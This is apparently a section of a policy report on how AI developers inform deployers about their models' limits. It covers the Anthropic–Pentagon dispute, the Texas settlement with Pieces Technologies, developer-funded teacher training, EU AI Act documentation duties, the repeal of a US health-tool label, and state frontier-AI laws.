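Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense suggests that acceptable-use policies do not serve only to protect developers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department would not accept restrictions, and Anthropic refused to drop them even though the department was a valuable customer. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lost the company government business and put its work with military contractors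 in doubt.

Courts have disagreed about the designation. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that a federal court in California found a parallel designation, made under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. These rulings concern the government's powers and do not establish whether the two restrictions were wise.

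Anthropic's usage policy bans weapons development, battlefield management and tracking people without their consent, but lets the company agree to different restrictions with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic held out for two restrictions when it could have dropped them and kept the customer, which is hard to explain as protection against liability.

Anthropic may still have had commercial reasons, since a reputation for caution may attract other customers and help it keep staff, and those benefits could in principle exceed the lost revenue. But it gave up definite revenue for an uncertain gain. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued publicly that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic therefore told a deployer, against its own immediate interest, that its product was unfit for a use the deployer wanted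 to keep open.

The episode shows that not every restriction exists to protect the seller. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary guidance, because Anthropic was refusing to permit two extreme uses. A company can refuse to allow its model in autonomous weapons and still not tell a hospital how often AI-written clinical notes are incomplete.

### The Texas settlement with Pieces

The enforcement case closest to the hospital's problem comes from Texas. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it and supplying patient data in real time. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

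Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety, in breach of the state's law against deceptive trade practices. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The two sides settled in September 2024 without a penalty, and no court decided whether the rate was accurate. Pieces later complained that the attorney general's announcement misrepresented the settlement.

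A rate that low is very hard to verify. A tester would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to be 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. It also matters whether errors are counted per summary or per statement. If each summary contained 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements would mean one in every 5,000 summaries. Someone also has to decide which errors are severe, and an omission may not count as a hallucination.

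The settlement addresses these problems directly. Whenever Pieces advertises a measurement of its product's accuracy, it must define the measure and explain how it calculated the result, or else have an independent auditor support the claim. It may not mislead customers about the product's accuracy, its testing or its purpose. It must also give all current and future customers documentation that covers:

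- the kinds of data and models it used for training;
- the product's intended purpose and use, with the training or documentation needed to use it properly;
- limitations that the company knows or reasonably could know, including the risk that an inaccurate output injures a patient or costs someone money;
- misuses that could make inaccurate outputs or harm more likely;
- whatever else customers reasonably need to understand outputs, watch for patterns of error and avoid misuse.

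These duties last five years. They are much more useful to a hospital than a general warning, especially the duty to help customers notice patterns of error. The phrase "reasonably could know" also gives Pieces less reason to avoid looking for faults, since the company cannot excuse leaving out a limitation merely by saying it never tested for it.

The settlement binds only Pieces and sets no precedent for other companies. It does not require a particular error rate or prescribe how Pieces should test its product. But because the state relied on an ordinary consumer protection law, other attorneys general could seek the same documentation without waiting for AI legislation.

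### State lawsuits and federal inquiries in 2026

Several states have since applied consumer protection law to chatbots. In January 2026, Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies over Character.AI, an app that lets people talk with invented characters. The state alleges that the company presented the app as harmless entertainment although it exposed children to sexual content and encouraged self-harm. As in the Pieces case, the state compares what the company told the public with how its product behaved. Because Character.AI is a consumer app, the case may reveal little about guidance for hospitals or banks.

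CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had confirmed sending subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the FTC later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and was acting under its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

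A subpoena demands information and does not mean that the FTC has found either company's safety claims false. To bring a deception case, the agency would have to identify a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. Broad statements such as "we build with safety first", from OpenAI's usage policies, are hard to test, whereas a stated error rate or a claim that a safeguard blocks a certain use can be compared with internal records. Enforcement against false claims may therefore make sellers' claims more accurate but less specific, unless the regulator requires documentation, as Texas did.

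### What court records leave out

Lawsuits and investigations can produce evidence that an audit of published documents cannot. Plaintiffs and regulators can demand test results, emails and earlier drafts, and can question employees under oath. This evidence could show whether a developer knew its tool omitted allergies and who decided not to mention it in the manual. Court filings also commit a company to a position on what it owed its customers, as OpenAI's answer to the Raines did.

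The number of lawsuits against a developer is a poor measure of how often its guidance fails, because the cases that arise are far from typical. Lawyers tend to take cases with grave injuries and a clear written record, such as a long chat history, and attorneys general choose cases that will attract public support. No lawsuit follows when software omits a patient's allergy but a nurse notices in time, or when nobody connects the omission with the software.

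When a case settles, no trial takes place that could produce more evidence. A company may settle because it expects to lose, or because a trial would cost more than the concession. Pieces denied the allegation and agreed to better documentation, so outsiders cannot tell from the settlement which side was right about the rate.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard business contracts require customers to take disputes to binding arbitration, which usually happens in private. A parent or an injured patient who never signed those terms can sue in open court, but a hospital that believes the documentation misled it may have to make its case to an arbitrator. The public record will therefore contain few complaints from deployers, even if many are dissatisfied.

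## User training paid for by developers

A teacher or nurse who uses an AI tool at work will probably never read the contract for it, but may well take a course on using it. Developers offer many of these courses free, and they also pay unions and other organisations to teach them. A developer that writes a course has the same conflict of interest as one that writes a manual. If it only pays for the course, its influence depends on who chooses the content.

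### The developers' own courses

OpenAI Academy has 14 free courses that take about 18 hours in total. According to OpenAI, 13 focus on one of its products, and the other is a three-hour course for managers on strategy and adoption. Learners need a ChatGPT account to start. To earn a badge, they must score at least 80 per cent on a test of 10 to 20 questions, and those who fail can try again with a new selection of questions.

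One 70-minute course is mainly about finding and diagnosing failures. It is for people who build applications on OpenAI's models, so it could help the integrator that makes a hospital's note-writing tool. The hospital's doctors would more likely take the introductory course, which covers writing clearer prompts, reviewing outputs and using AI responsibly.

OpenAI aims to certify 10 million Americans by 2030, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s New AI Foundations Course Promises ‘Job-Ready’ Skills and Credential*, and is piloting its certificates with California State University, which also buys its software. Anthropic's *Teaching AI Fluency* is one of the company's nine courses on Coursera, which have 67,229 learners between them. Microsoft has announced a $4 billion programme and Google a $1 billion one, but both sums include free access to the companies' products, so it is unclear how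 much goes to training.

Universities and public institutions also recommend these courses. Stanford University IT's *AI Fluency* describes Anthropic's main course as "vendor-neutral" because its methods work with any assistant, although its examples use Claude. ORISE, a US government science education institute, lists the same course among its resources. Both name Anthropic as the source, but readers may still trust the course more because these institutions recommend it.

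### What the outlines cover

The table compares OpenAI's course for schoolteachers and Anthropic's main course with the programme of a teachers' academy that both companies help to fund. Each has a public outline and is either for teachers or a general introduction. Three outlines are too few to count as a survey, and a lesson may be franker or vaguer than its title suggests.

| Subject | OpenAI, *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers* | Anthropic, *AI Fluency: Framework & Foundations* | National Academy for AI Instruction |
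|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Reviewing outputs critically | One lesson on capabilities and limitations, others on judging outputs | Sessions on critical thinking; a badge in ethics and safety |
| When not to use AI | No separate topic | Part of "Delegation", on dividing work between people and AI | A session on "cognitive offloading", or letting AI do the thinking |
| Competing products | None named | Examples use Claude | Workshops use several companies' tools |
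| Privacy | Part of responsible use | Part of "Diligence" in the follow-up course for educators | Part of AI literacy |

In *ChatGPT Foundations for Teachers*, Pavco-Giaccia (2025) calls responsible use a central theme of the OpenAI course and says that teachers learn to respect privacy, human oversight and school policies. The practical content covers planning lessons, writing rubrics and personalising ChatGPT. The four videos OpenAI suggests alongside the course all cover ChatGPT features, such as plugins and scheduled tasks.

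Anthropic's outline devotes more space to judgement. Two professors, Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, built its framework from their own research, and Anthropic later adopted it. This may be why so little of the outline is tied to one product. However, neither company's outline has a lesson on particular tasks that its own model does badly.

UNESCO, a public body, published a framework of AI competencies for teachers in 2024. Six of the 15 competencies concern human agency, accountability, social responsibility or ethics, including safe use, which is a larger share than in either company's outline. But the framework lists what teachers should know and gives no practical instruction, so a teacher planning a lesson would get more from OpenAI's training.

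### The teachers' academy

The American Federation of Teachers, the second-largest teachers' union in the United States, announced the National Academy for AI Instruction in July 2025. The academy plans to train 400,000 teachers in five years, about one in ten US teachers. *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (Gecker, 2025) reports that Microsoft is giving $12.5 million, OpenAI $8 million in cash and $2 million in technical resources, and Anthropic $500,000. The total is $23 million, or $57.50 per teacher, and it also has to pay for a building in New York.

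In return, Gecker writes, the companies get a chance to make inroads into schools. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) promises course developers early access to its technology, credits for building their own tools, and help with connecting AI to schools' learning systems. The help is useful, but a school that has connected its systems to one company's product may be slow to switch to another.

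Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, told Gecker that the union had approached the companies because nobody else would pay. Teachers do seem to need the training. *In the AI Revolution, Who Gets to Lead the Nation's Classrooms?* (Buyinza, 2026), an AFT article, cites a survey by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation in which nearly 70 per cent of teachers had received no guidance on using AI for one-to-one teaching. The foundation is not neutral either, since it worked with OpenAI on a training event for school staff in summer 2026.

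The union negotiated terms to protect the content. Educators design and lead the sessions, the union owns the materials, and the training must include tools from several companies. The National Education Association, the country's largest teachers' union, obtained similar terms for a $325,000 grant from Microsoft. AFT's *On the Formation of a National Academy for AI Instruction*, a resolution that the union's executive council adopted two weeks after the launch, also promises educators "robust representation" on the academy's decision-making bodies but does not guarantee them a majority.

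Having several funders reduces bias towards any one company's product. If a session favoured Copilot over ChatGPT, OpenAI would have reason to complain. But all three companies gain when teachers use AI more, so none has a commercial reason to object to a course that is too enthusiastic about AI in general.

### Who writes the academy's courses

John Holleran, an academy instructor, says in Buyinza's article that the companies take no part in developing course content. Their representatives sometimes visit to answer questions and collect teachers' feedback. Sparks (2026), in *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*, reports that Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had "kept their promises" not to influence the curriculum. Holleran and Weingarten both work for the organisation that accepted the money, so an outside account is better evidence. Sparks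 (2026), in *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses*, describes a session in March where teachers trained other teachers "with limited support from developers".

A remark from August 2025, before the academy opened, fits less well. A Microsoft manager told EdTech Magazine (2025), "We’re developing a teacher fluency literacy track". By "we" she may have meant Microsoft, the academy or both. The contracts could show what the companies are allowed to do, but *American Federation of Teachers (AFT) Partnerships with Ed Tech Companies, 2022-25* (2025), a critical history compiled by campus labour activists, had to reconstruct the partnerships from public statements.

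The sessions use competing products. At a workshop in San Antonio in September 2025, about 50 teachers made lesson plans with ChatGPT, Copilot, two tools designed for schools, and Gemini, whose maker, Google, is not a funder. The sessions also cover more subjects than a sales course would need. *National Academy for AI Instruction*, published by UFT, the New York branch that houses the academy, reports more than 20 approved trainings since September 2025, including the one on cognitive offloading. A course run by teachers has therefore covered over-reliance, which developers rarely mention on their model cards, although a title and a short description are weak evidence of what the instructor teaches.

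### Objections to the money

Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025) collects the main criticisms made when the academy launched. Audrey Watters, an education technology writer, called it "not so much an ‘academy’ as a storefront". Matt Miller, a teacher and author, said that company training tends to say little about students who let AI do their thinking and always returns to the company's product. The union's research director, Rob Weil, replied that developers who insist on their own tools "don’t get to engage with us".

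Weil's reply addresses favouritism between brands, but not Watters's complaint that the union endorses the whole industry by working with it. Another critic, Zarek Drozda of the coalition Data Science 4 Everyone, welcomed the money but wanted teachers to learn when and why a tool might be wrong. His standard is the most useful for judging a course, because instructors could apply it to every session, whoever pays.

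The AFT's California affiliate, CFT, resolved in October 2025 to oppose the funding, calling it a "massive conflict of interest" that weakens members who are trying to keep untested tools out of their classrooms (CFT, 2025). It barred its officers and staff from helping with any AFT programme subsidised by education technology companies without its executive council's approval, and asked the AFT to disclose its legal and financial arrangements with the companies. Locals in Los Angeles and San Francisco had already passed resolutions against the funding.

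The AFT's later conduct suggests that the funding has not won its support on policy. In May 2026 Weingarten proposed banning pupils' direct use of AI in elementary schools, banning companion chatbots for under-16s and taxing large technology companies. Delegates at the union's July convention voted to campaign for limits on student use and for a tax on AI developers, according to Education Week's *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026). Funders are very unlikely to have wanted any of these measures. However, far fewer people see what happens in a three-hour workshop than follow the union's policy, which members and reporters watch closely.

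Weingarten also asked the federal government to develop teacher training independent of AI developers, effectively conceding that the academy is second best. The National Science Foundation is funding a two-year teacher-training project under a presidential order on AI education (Education Week, 2026). The foundation's acting head said the project would help bring AI into classrooms and prepare "innovators, builders and leaders". A government has no AI product to sell, but it can be as eager as a company for people to use AI.

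### A safety standard for the funders

The academy now also judges its funders' products. Microsoft signed the academy's privacy and safety standard for schools in September 2026, and Anthropic followed on 10 November. Modan (2026) reports in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* that Anthropic must tell schools and families what data its products collect, what protections the products have and where they fall short. Texas obtained similar documentation from Pieces, but in this case a union secured it by bargaining. How much schools learn will depend on whether Anthropic describes specific failures or just gives another notice that outputs may be wrong.

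The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) describes itself as a "seal of excellence". The academy has a conflict of interest in awarding the seal to companies that fund it, since refusing Microsoft would mean offending its largest funder. The terms are still demanding. Companies may not train models on student or educator data, apart from a narrow exception for safety, and Weingarten said the companies had been slow to sign because they would have to change their products.

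The standard applies to products designed mainly for education and used under an agreement with a school or district, and excludes general-purpose products. A teacher who tries ChatGPT at a workshop and keeps using it at home with a personal account therefore gets none of its protection. Districts must also ask for the terms, and the children's advocate Josh Golin complained in Common Dreams that the Microsoft deal therefore "places an unfair burden on schools".

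A developer may itself be unsure what to tell teachers about privacy. When Anthropic launched Claude for Teachers in the summer of 2026, it pledged to align the product with the federal law on student records. According to Sparks (2026) in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*, Anthropic clarified in August that teachers who uploaded student work without further district approval might still break that law. A teacher who trained in July could have learned to upload essays for marking and never heard about the correction.

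### What happened in medicine

Doctors must keep taking courses throughout their careers, and drug companies have long paid for many of them. In the 1980s the American physician Marjorie Bowman compared two courses on the same class of heart drugs, each funded by a different company. Speakers tended to mention good effects more often when discussing the sponsor's drug. In a follow-up, Bowman and David Pearle asked doctors about their prescribing before and after three such courses. Reported prescribing increased more for the sponsors' products.

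James Orlowski and Leon Wateska directly measured the use of two drugs in a 1992 study. The drugs' makers had invited doctors from one hospital to all-expenses-paid symposia at holiday resorts. Afterwards, the hospital's average use of one drug rose from 81 units to 272, and its use of the other rose from 34 to 87. National use did not change in the same way. Most of the doctors had said beforehand that such a trip would not affect their prescribing.

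These studies are old and small, and the last cannot separate the effect of the teaching from that of a free holiday. A rise in prescribing also does not prove harm, because the new drug may have been better. Still, a 2000 review of the wider literature by Ashley Wazana found the same association between sponsored courses and prescribing of the sponsor's drug.

The American body that accredits such courses responded by limiting companies' control over them. Companies that make or sell medical products cannot be accredited providers. They may give grants to an independent provider but may not choose the topics or speakers, and the provider must identify and mitigate speakers' financial ties as well as disclose them. Requiring mitigation is sensible, given how little disclosure helped in Cain and colleagues' experiments. Under these rules, the teachers' academy looks like an acceptable provider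 with commercial grants, provided the companies stay out of the content, but OpenAI Academy could not be accredited because a developer runs it.

The comparison with medicine has limits. Doctors choose a drug for each patient, so a biased course can change sales the next day, whereas a teacher often uses whatever the district has bought. A biased AI course is also harder to correct, because teachers have no regulator-approved label to check it against, as doctors do for a drug. Still, the developer usually knows its software best, and a ban on developers' courses would deprive users of practical instruction that few others could keep up to date.

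OpenAI, Anthropic and the academy describe their training by the number of courses, learners or badges. Those descriptions offer no evidence that people who finish are better at judging when an AI system is likely to be wrong. OpenAI's multiple-choice tests can show that learners remember the lessons, but remembering them is a different skill from making that judgment. A better test would randomly assign teachers to a developer's course, an independent course or no course, then give them all the same AI-written lesson plans, some with planted errors. The developer's course would be effective if its graduates caught more errors without rejecting more good plans.

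### The European duty to train staff

Legal duties can increase demand for such courses. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU AI Act has required both developers and deployers to do what they can to give their staff a sufficient level of "AI literacy". The Act defines this as the skills and understanding to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The level required depends on the staff's knowledge, the setting and the people whom the system affects. A general course on prompting would therefore not be enough for a hospital, which would also have to teach its doctors something about errors in clinical notes.

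The Act does not prescribe a course or a certificate. The European Commission has advised that just asking staff to read a system's instructions for use may be insufficient, which gives deployers a reason to look for training. A free course with a completion badge is the easiest option for a busy manager to find and document, and developers are the ones who can afford to offer it free. As a result, a duty meant to make users more alert to risk could lead them to learn about risk from the company selling the system.

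In November 2025 the Commission proposed softening the Article 4 duty as part of the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. Under the proposal, the Commission and national governments would encourage companies to train their staff, instead of the companies being directly obliged to do so. Parliament and the member states negotiated changes to the package before adopting it, so a deployer should check the final wording of Article 4 before buying a course to comply. With a weaker duty, fewer managers would look for training just to have a certificate on file, but a hospital would also have less reason to pay for training about its own tool.

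## What changes when the law requires documentation for deployers

The July 2026 amendments to the EU AI Act weakened its staff training duty. Companies that supply or use AI must now support their staff's AI literacy instead of ensuring it. The amendments kept most of the content of the rules on written guidance but delayed many of them. For high-risk systems, the Act requires the supplier to write instructions for use and the deployer to follow them. A supplier covered by these rules must mention accuracy and known dangers, but it still chooses how to describe them.

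### Instructions that deployers must follow

The duty to write the instructions falls on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. For a hospital, this is usually the integrator. The European Commission's *Article 13*, an annotated copy of the law as amended, lists what the instructions must contain:

- the system's intended purpose;
- the level of accuracy that deployers can expect, and how the provider measured it;
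- known and foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy;
- known or foreseeable dangers to health, safety or fundamental rights, including those that arise from foreseeable misuse;
- the measures people should take to oversee the system;
- the maintenance it needs and how to read its logs.

A notice that "outputs may contain errors" would not be enough, because the provider has to state a level of accuracy. But the provider chooses the measure and, as with the sepsis models, could use whichever of several established definitions gives the best result and still be correct. The Act requires results for particular groups of people only "when appropriate", and the provider is the first to decide when that is.

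The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to use the system according to its instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor it on the basis of those instructions. The seller's instructions therefore determine much of what the law requires of its customer. Breaking an acceptable-use policy is a breach of contract, whereas ignoring these instructions can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for a large organisation).

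Suppose a company sells schools software that marks essays, a use the Act treats as high-risk. The company writes in the instructions that a teacher must check every mark. Checking 600 essays at five minutes each would take a school's teachers 50 hours. The instruction costs the company nothing and protects it if a pupil receives the wrong mark. If the company instead writes little about monitoring, the school's duty to monitor the software on the basis of the instructions requires little, and errors may continue unnoticed.

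Other parts of the Act limit this power. The instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and the provider faces the same maximum fine as the deployer. Deployers may decide how to use their own staff and resources to carry out the oversight measures. If a deployer has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk, as when a hospital learns of a danger from its own doctors, it must suspend use and inform both the provider and the authorities.

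The provider's description of a system's intended purpose also affects who bears the provider's legal duties. Under Article 25, a deployer that uses an ordinary system for a new, high-risk purpose legally becomes the provider and takes on those duties. A developer that describes its assistant as unsuitable for decisions about patients can therefore leave those duties to a hospital that uses it for such decisions anyway. This is reasonable if the hospital ignored a sincere warning, but less so if the developer's salespeople encouraged the use.

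The hospital's note-writing tool may fall outside these rules. AI in medical devices is high-risk if the device needs approval from an outside body, but software that only records what the doctor and patient said may not count as a medical device. In that case, the integrator does not have to state how often the tool omits an allergy, even after the rules take effect.

### What integrators learn about the model

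An integrator cannot write good instructions without information about the underlying model. Since August 2025, the Act has required developers of general-purpose models to supply some of it. The European Commission's *Article 53* describes two sets of documents. The first, which includes the testing process and results, must be given to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these developers, if it asks. The second goes to integrators and must be enough to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and let them meet their own legal duties.

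*Annex XII*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a less ambitious minimum for the documentation given to integrators. The minimum includes the tasks the model is meant to perform, the acceptable-use policy, the formats of inputs and outputs, and information about the training data, but not test results or error rates. An integrator could argue that nobody can understand a model's limitations without such figures, but the annex doesn't settle the point in the integrator's favour.

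The Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply, includes a Model Documentation Form. The form marks each item as intended for integrators, the AI Office or national authorities. Developers that sign the Code's transparency chapter also promise to answer integrators' reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so both have to show in some other way that their documentation is adequate.

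An integrator that receives too little documentation can complain to the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the integrator must identify itself, give reasons and, if possible, attach evidence. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, but a small software firm may still hesitate to accuse the company whose model its product depends on. Hospitals and schools cannot use this channel unless they build systems themselves. Otherwise, they depend on the integrator to request the information and pass it on.

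### Postponed duties and new liability

The EU was due to make instructions for use compulsory for many AI systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed this a few days beforehand. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the requirement will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used by schools and employers, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products. The Omnibus also postpones the deployers' own duties. The law firm notes that many of the technical standards companies need are still being prepared, which is a practical reason for the delay, but deployers have to manage without the instructions in the meantime.

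The EU's new Product Liability Directive starts sooner. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim from the maker of a defective component, which could include the developer of a model inside an integrator's tool. Neither company can exclude its liability to that person by contract. A patient harmed by an omitted allergy would have to show that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but would not have to prove negligence.

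In such claims, courts will consider a product's instructions when deciding whether it was as safe as people were entitled to expect. They must presume a defect if the maker broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, or if it failed to disclose evidence that the court had ordered it to produce. The directive's preamble states that a maker cannot escape liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect, so makers have less incentive to add general warnings.

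It also gives makers less reason to avoid looking for faults. A maker can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but not merely by showing that it didn't know about the defect. If a week of listening to recorded consultations would have revealed the omissions, a company that never listened to them cannot use this defence.

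Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a hospital that spends thousands of hours correcting notes still has to rely on its contract to recover that loss. The directive also applies after someone has been hurt, whereas instructions for use are supposed to help the deployer prevent the injury.

### The American label for predictive health tools

American hospitals already receive mandatory information about some AI tools, but the requirement is about to end. ONC (2024), the federal office that certifies health records software, made providing this information a condition of certification. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that, from January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These included who had built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known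 risks, the data behind it, how the developer had validated it and how well it performed. A hospital with a sepsis alert could have used this information to ask how the seller defined sepsis, the detail that explained much of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's.

According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the labeling duty covered tools that the records company supplied as part of its certified software. A hospital that bought a tool separately might therefore get no label. Healthcare IT News' *ASTP finalizes just part of HTI-2* quotes the office as saying that it had not required software to indicate when attributes from other companies were missing. Such an indication would have been useful because buyers can draw conclusions from missing information only if they notice that it is missing.

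In December 2025 the office proposed abolishing both the label and a related duty to manage the tools' risks. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that it had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also knew of no evidence that the label had led anyone to remove a bad algorithm or test one on local patients. The office had forecast that better sepsis detection alone would save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it now concluded that such benefits were not appearing.

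This is a failure of the forecast, but the evidence for it is thin. The label had existed for less than a year, and the office cited no survey of hospitals or records of who had opened it. Records companies can often see which screens users open, so they may well have known whether clinicians opened the label, but they also had an interest in the answer. Those companies also supplied the office's evidence that clinicians lacked the time or training to use the labels, and the office cited a letter from their trade body. That body, the EHR Association (2026), later said it was pleased that the office had adopted a number of its recommendations.

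The companies also complained, more fairly, that the rule did not cover other businesses selling similar AI, so a certified company paid for documentation that a competitor could skip. Extending the rule to competitors would have solved this just as well as abolishing the rule would have, though the office may not have had the power to extend it through a certification programme.

The office published its final rule on 28 October 2026. A large majority of the public comments had opposed removing the AI label, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some argued that its real readers were the staff who buy and oversee software rather than doctors at the bedside. The office removed 14 of its 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, but it still abolished the label. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives 28 December 2026 as the effective date for most of the rule, so the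 duty ends in about three weeks.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the model changes. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a rural hospital with one software supplier has less leverage. A general rule helped such rural hospitals most because they did not have to bargain for the attributes.

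### State laws and catastrophic risk

Several American states now require the largest developers to publish safety documents. Most of these laws address a different problem, so they don't fill the gap for a hospital.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A note-writing tool that harmed 60 patients in 60 separate consultations would not meet this definition. Deployers do get a little information, because developers must publish a new frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. The law also forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not about error rates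 in clinical notes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect the same day. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers, with audits beginning in 2028. These audits could make a developer's statements about severe risks more reliable, but auditors need not examine how well the model works in a hospital.

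Colorado's law comes closer to what deployers need. Its 2024 AI Act covered systems used for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and health care. Developers would have had to give deployers a description of each system's suitable and harmful uses, training data and known limitations. Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which still requires developers to document such systems for deployers and is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Colorado has already moved the start of these duties twice, so the date is worth checking before relying on it.

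The table shows who receives the information under each rule.

| Rule | Recipient | Main subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Deployers | Accuracy, limits, dangers and oversight | Starts December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Integrators; authorities on request | Capabilities and limitations; test results for authorities | In force |
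| US label for predictive health tools | Hospitals and their staff | Data, validation, performance and known risks | Ends 28 December 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Deployers | Uses, data and limitations | Due January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Public and state | Catastrophic risk, with a short list of uses | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Public and state | Severe risks and incidents | Starts January 2027 |
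| Illinois SB 315 | Public and state | Severe risks, with audits from 2028 | Starts January 2027 |

### How complete compulsory documents are

The EU's duty to provide instructions for use has not started, so nobody can yet measure its effect. The nearest evidence comes from medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most AI devices before companies can sell them, and a summary becomes public. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) examined the summaries of 692 devices.

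| Information in the public summary | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Detailed results of performance studies | 46.1% |
| Age of the people studied | 18.4% |
| Their race or ethnicity | 3.6% |
| A link to a scientific publication on safety and effectiveness | 1.9% |
| Their social or economic background | 0.9% |

These products had passed FDA review, yet a hospital often could not learn from the summary whether the maker had tested the device on patients like its own. The maker may still have run those tests, because the FDA sees more than it publishes and the law does not require the summary to contain every item in the table. But the gaps show that a compulsory document can leave out facts its readers need if the rules don't require them.

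*Evaluating transparency in AI/ML model characteristics for FDA-reviewed medical devices* (2025) scored 1,012 devices on 17 kinds of information, such as the size of the dataset and the measures of accuracy. The average score was 3.3. Devices that the FDA reviewed after it issued principles for good machine-learning practice in 2021 scored 0.88 points higher than earlier ones, or about 5 per cent of the full scale. Those principles were not binding, so a binding rule might achieve more. The study had no comparison group that the principles did not cover, so reporting might have improved anyway as hospitals and journals asked more questions.

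European figures are similar. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr et al., 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 AI products for radiology, all approved for sale in the EU. The documentation contained between 6.4 and 60.9 per cent of the information the researchers looked for, with a median of 29.1 per cent. EU law already required makers to supply instructions with these devices but not to publish all of them, so hospitals that bought the products may have received more information.

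There is still no clean comparison between regulated and unregulated products. The device summaries look far more complete than the model cards on Hugging Face, but companies make the devices, while individuals upload most of those models. The difference could therefore reflect who writes the documents as much as what the law requires.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that deploy certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool qualifies, so an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that posted neither document broke the law.

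### Objections to documentation mandates

Critics of these mandates argue that companies will fill in the headings without saying anything informative. The American health label gives this some support, since its defenders could not point to a documented case where it had changed a decision. But a label can be useful even if few people read it, because one procurement officer who does may keep a poor tool away from hundreds of doctors who would never have opened the label. Some rules are also harder to satisfy with empty text. A company can fill a "limitations" heading with a general warning, but it has to run a test to report the expected accuracy and the circumstances that change it.

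Deployers can treat the documentation requirement as a formality too. In IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an adviser to companies describes deployers who regard documentation as the vendor's job. A hospital that files the instructions without reading them is unlikely to follow them.

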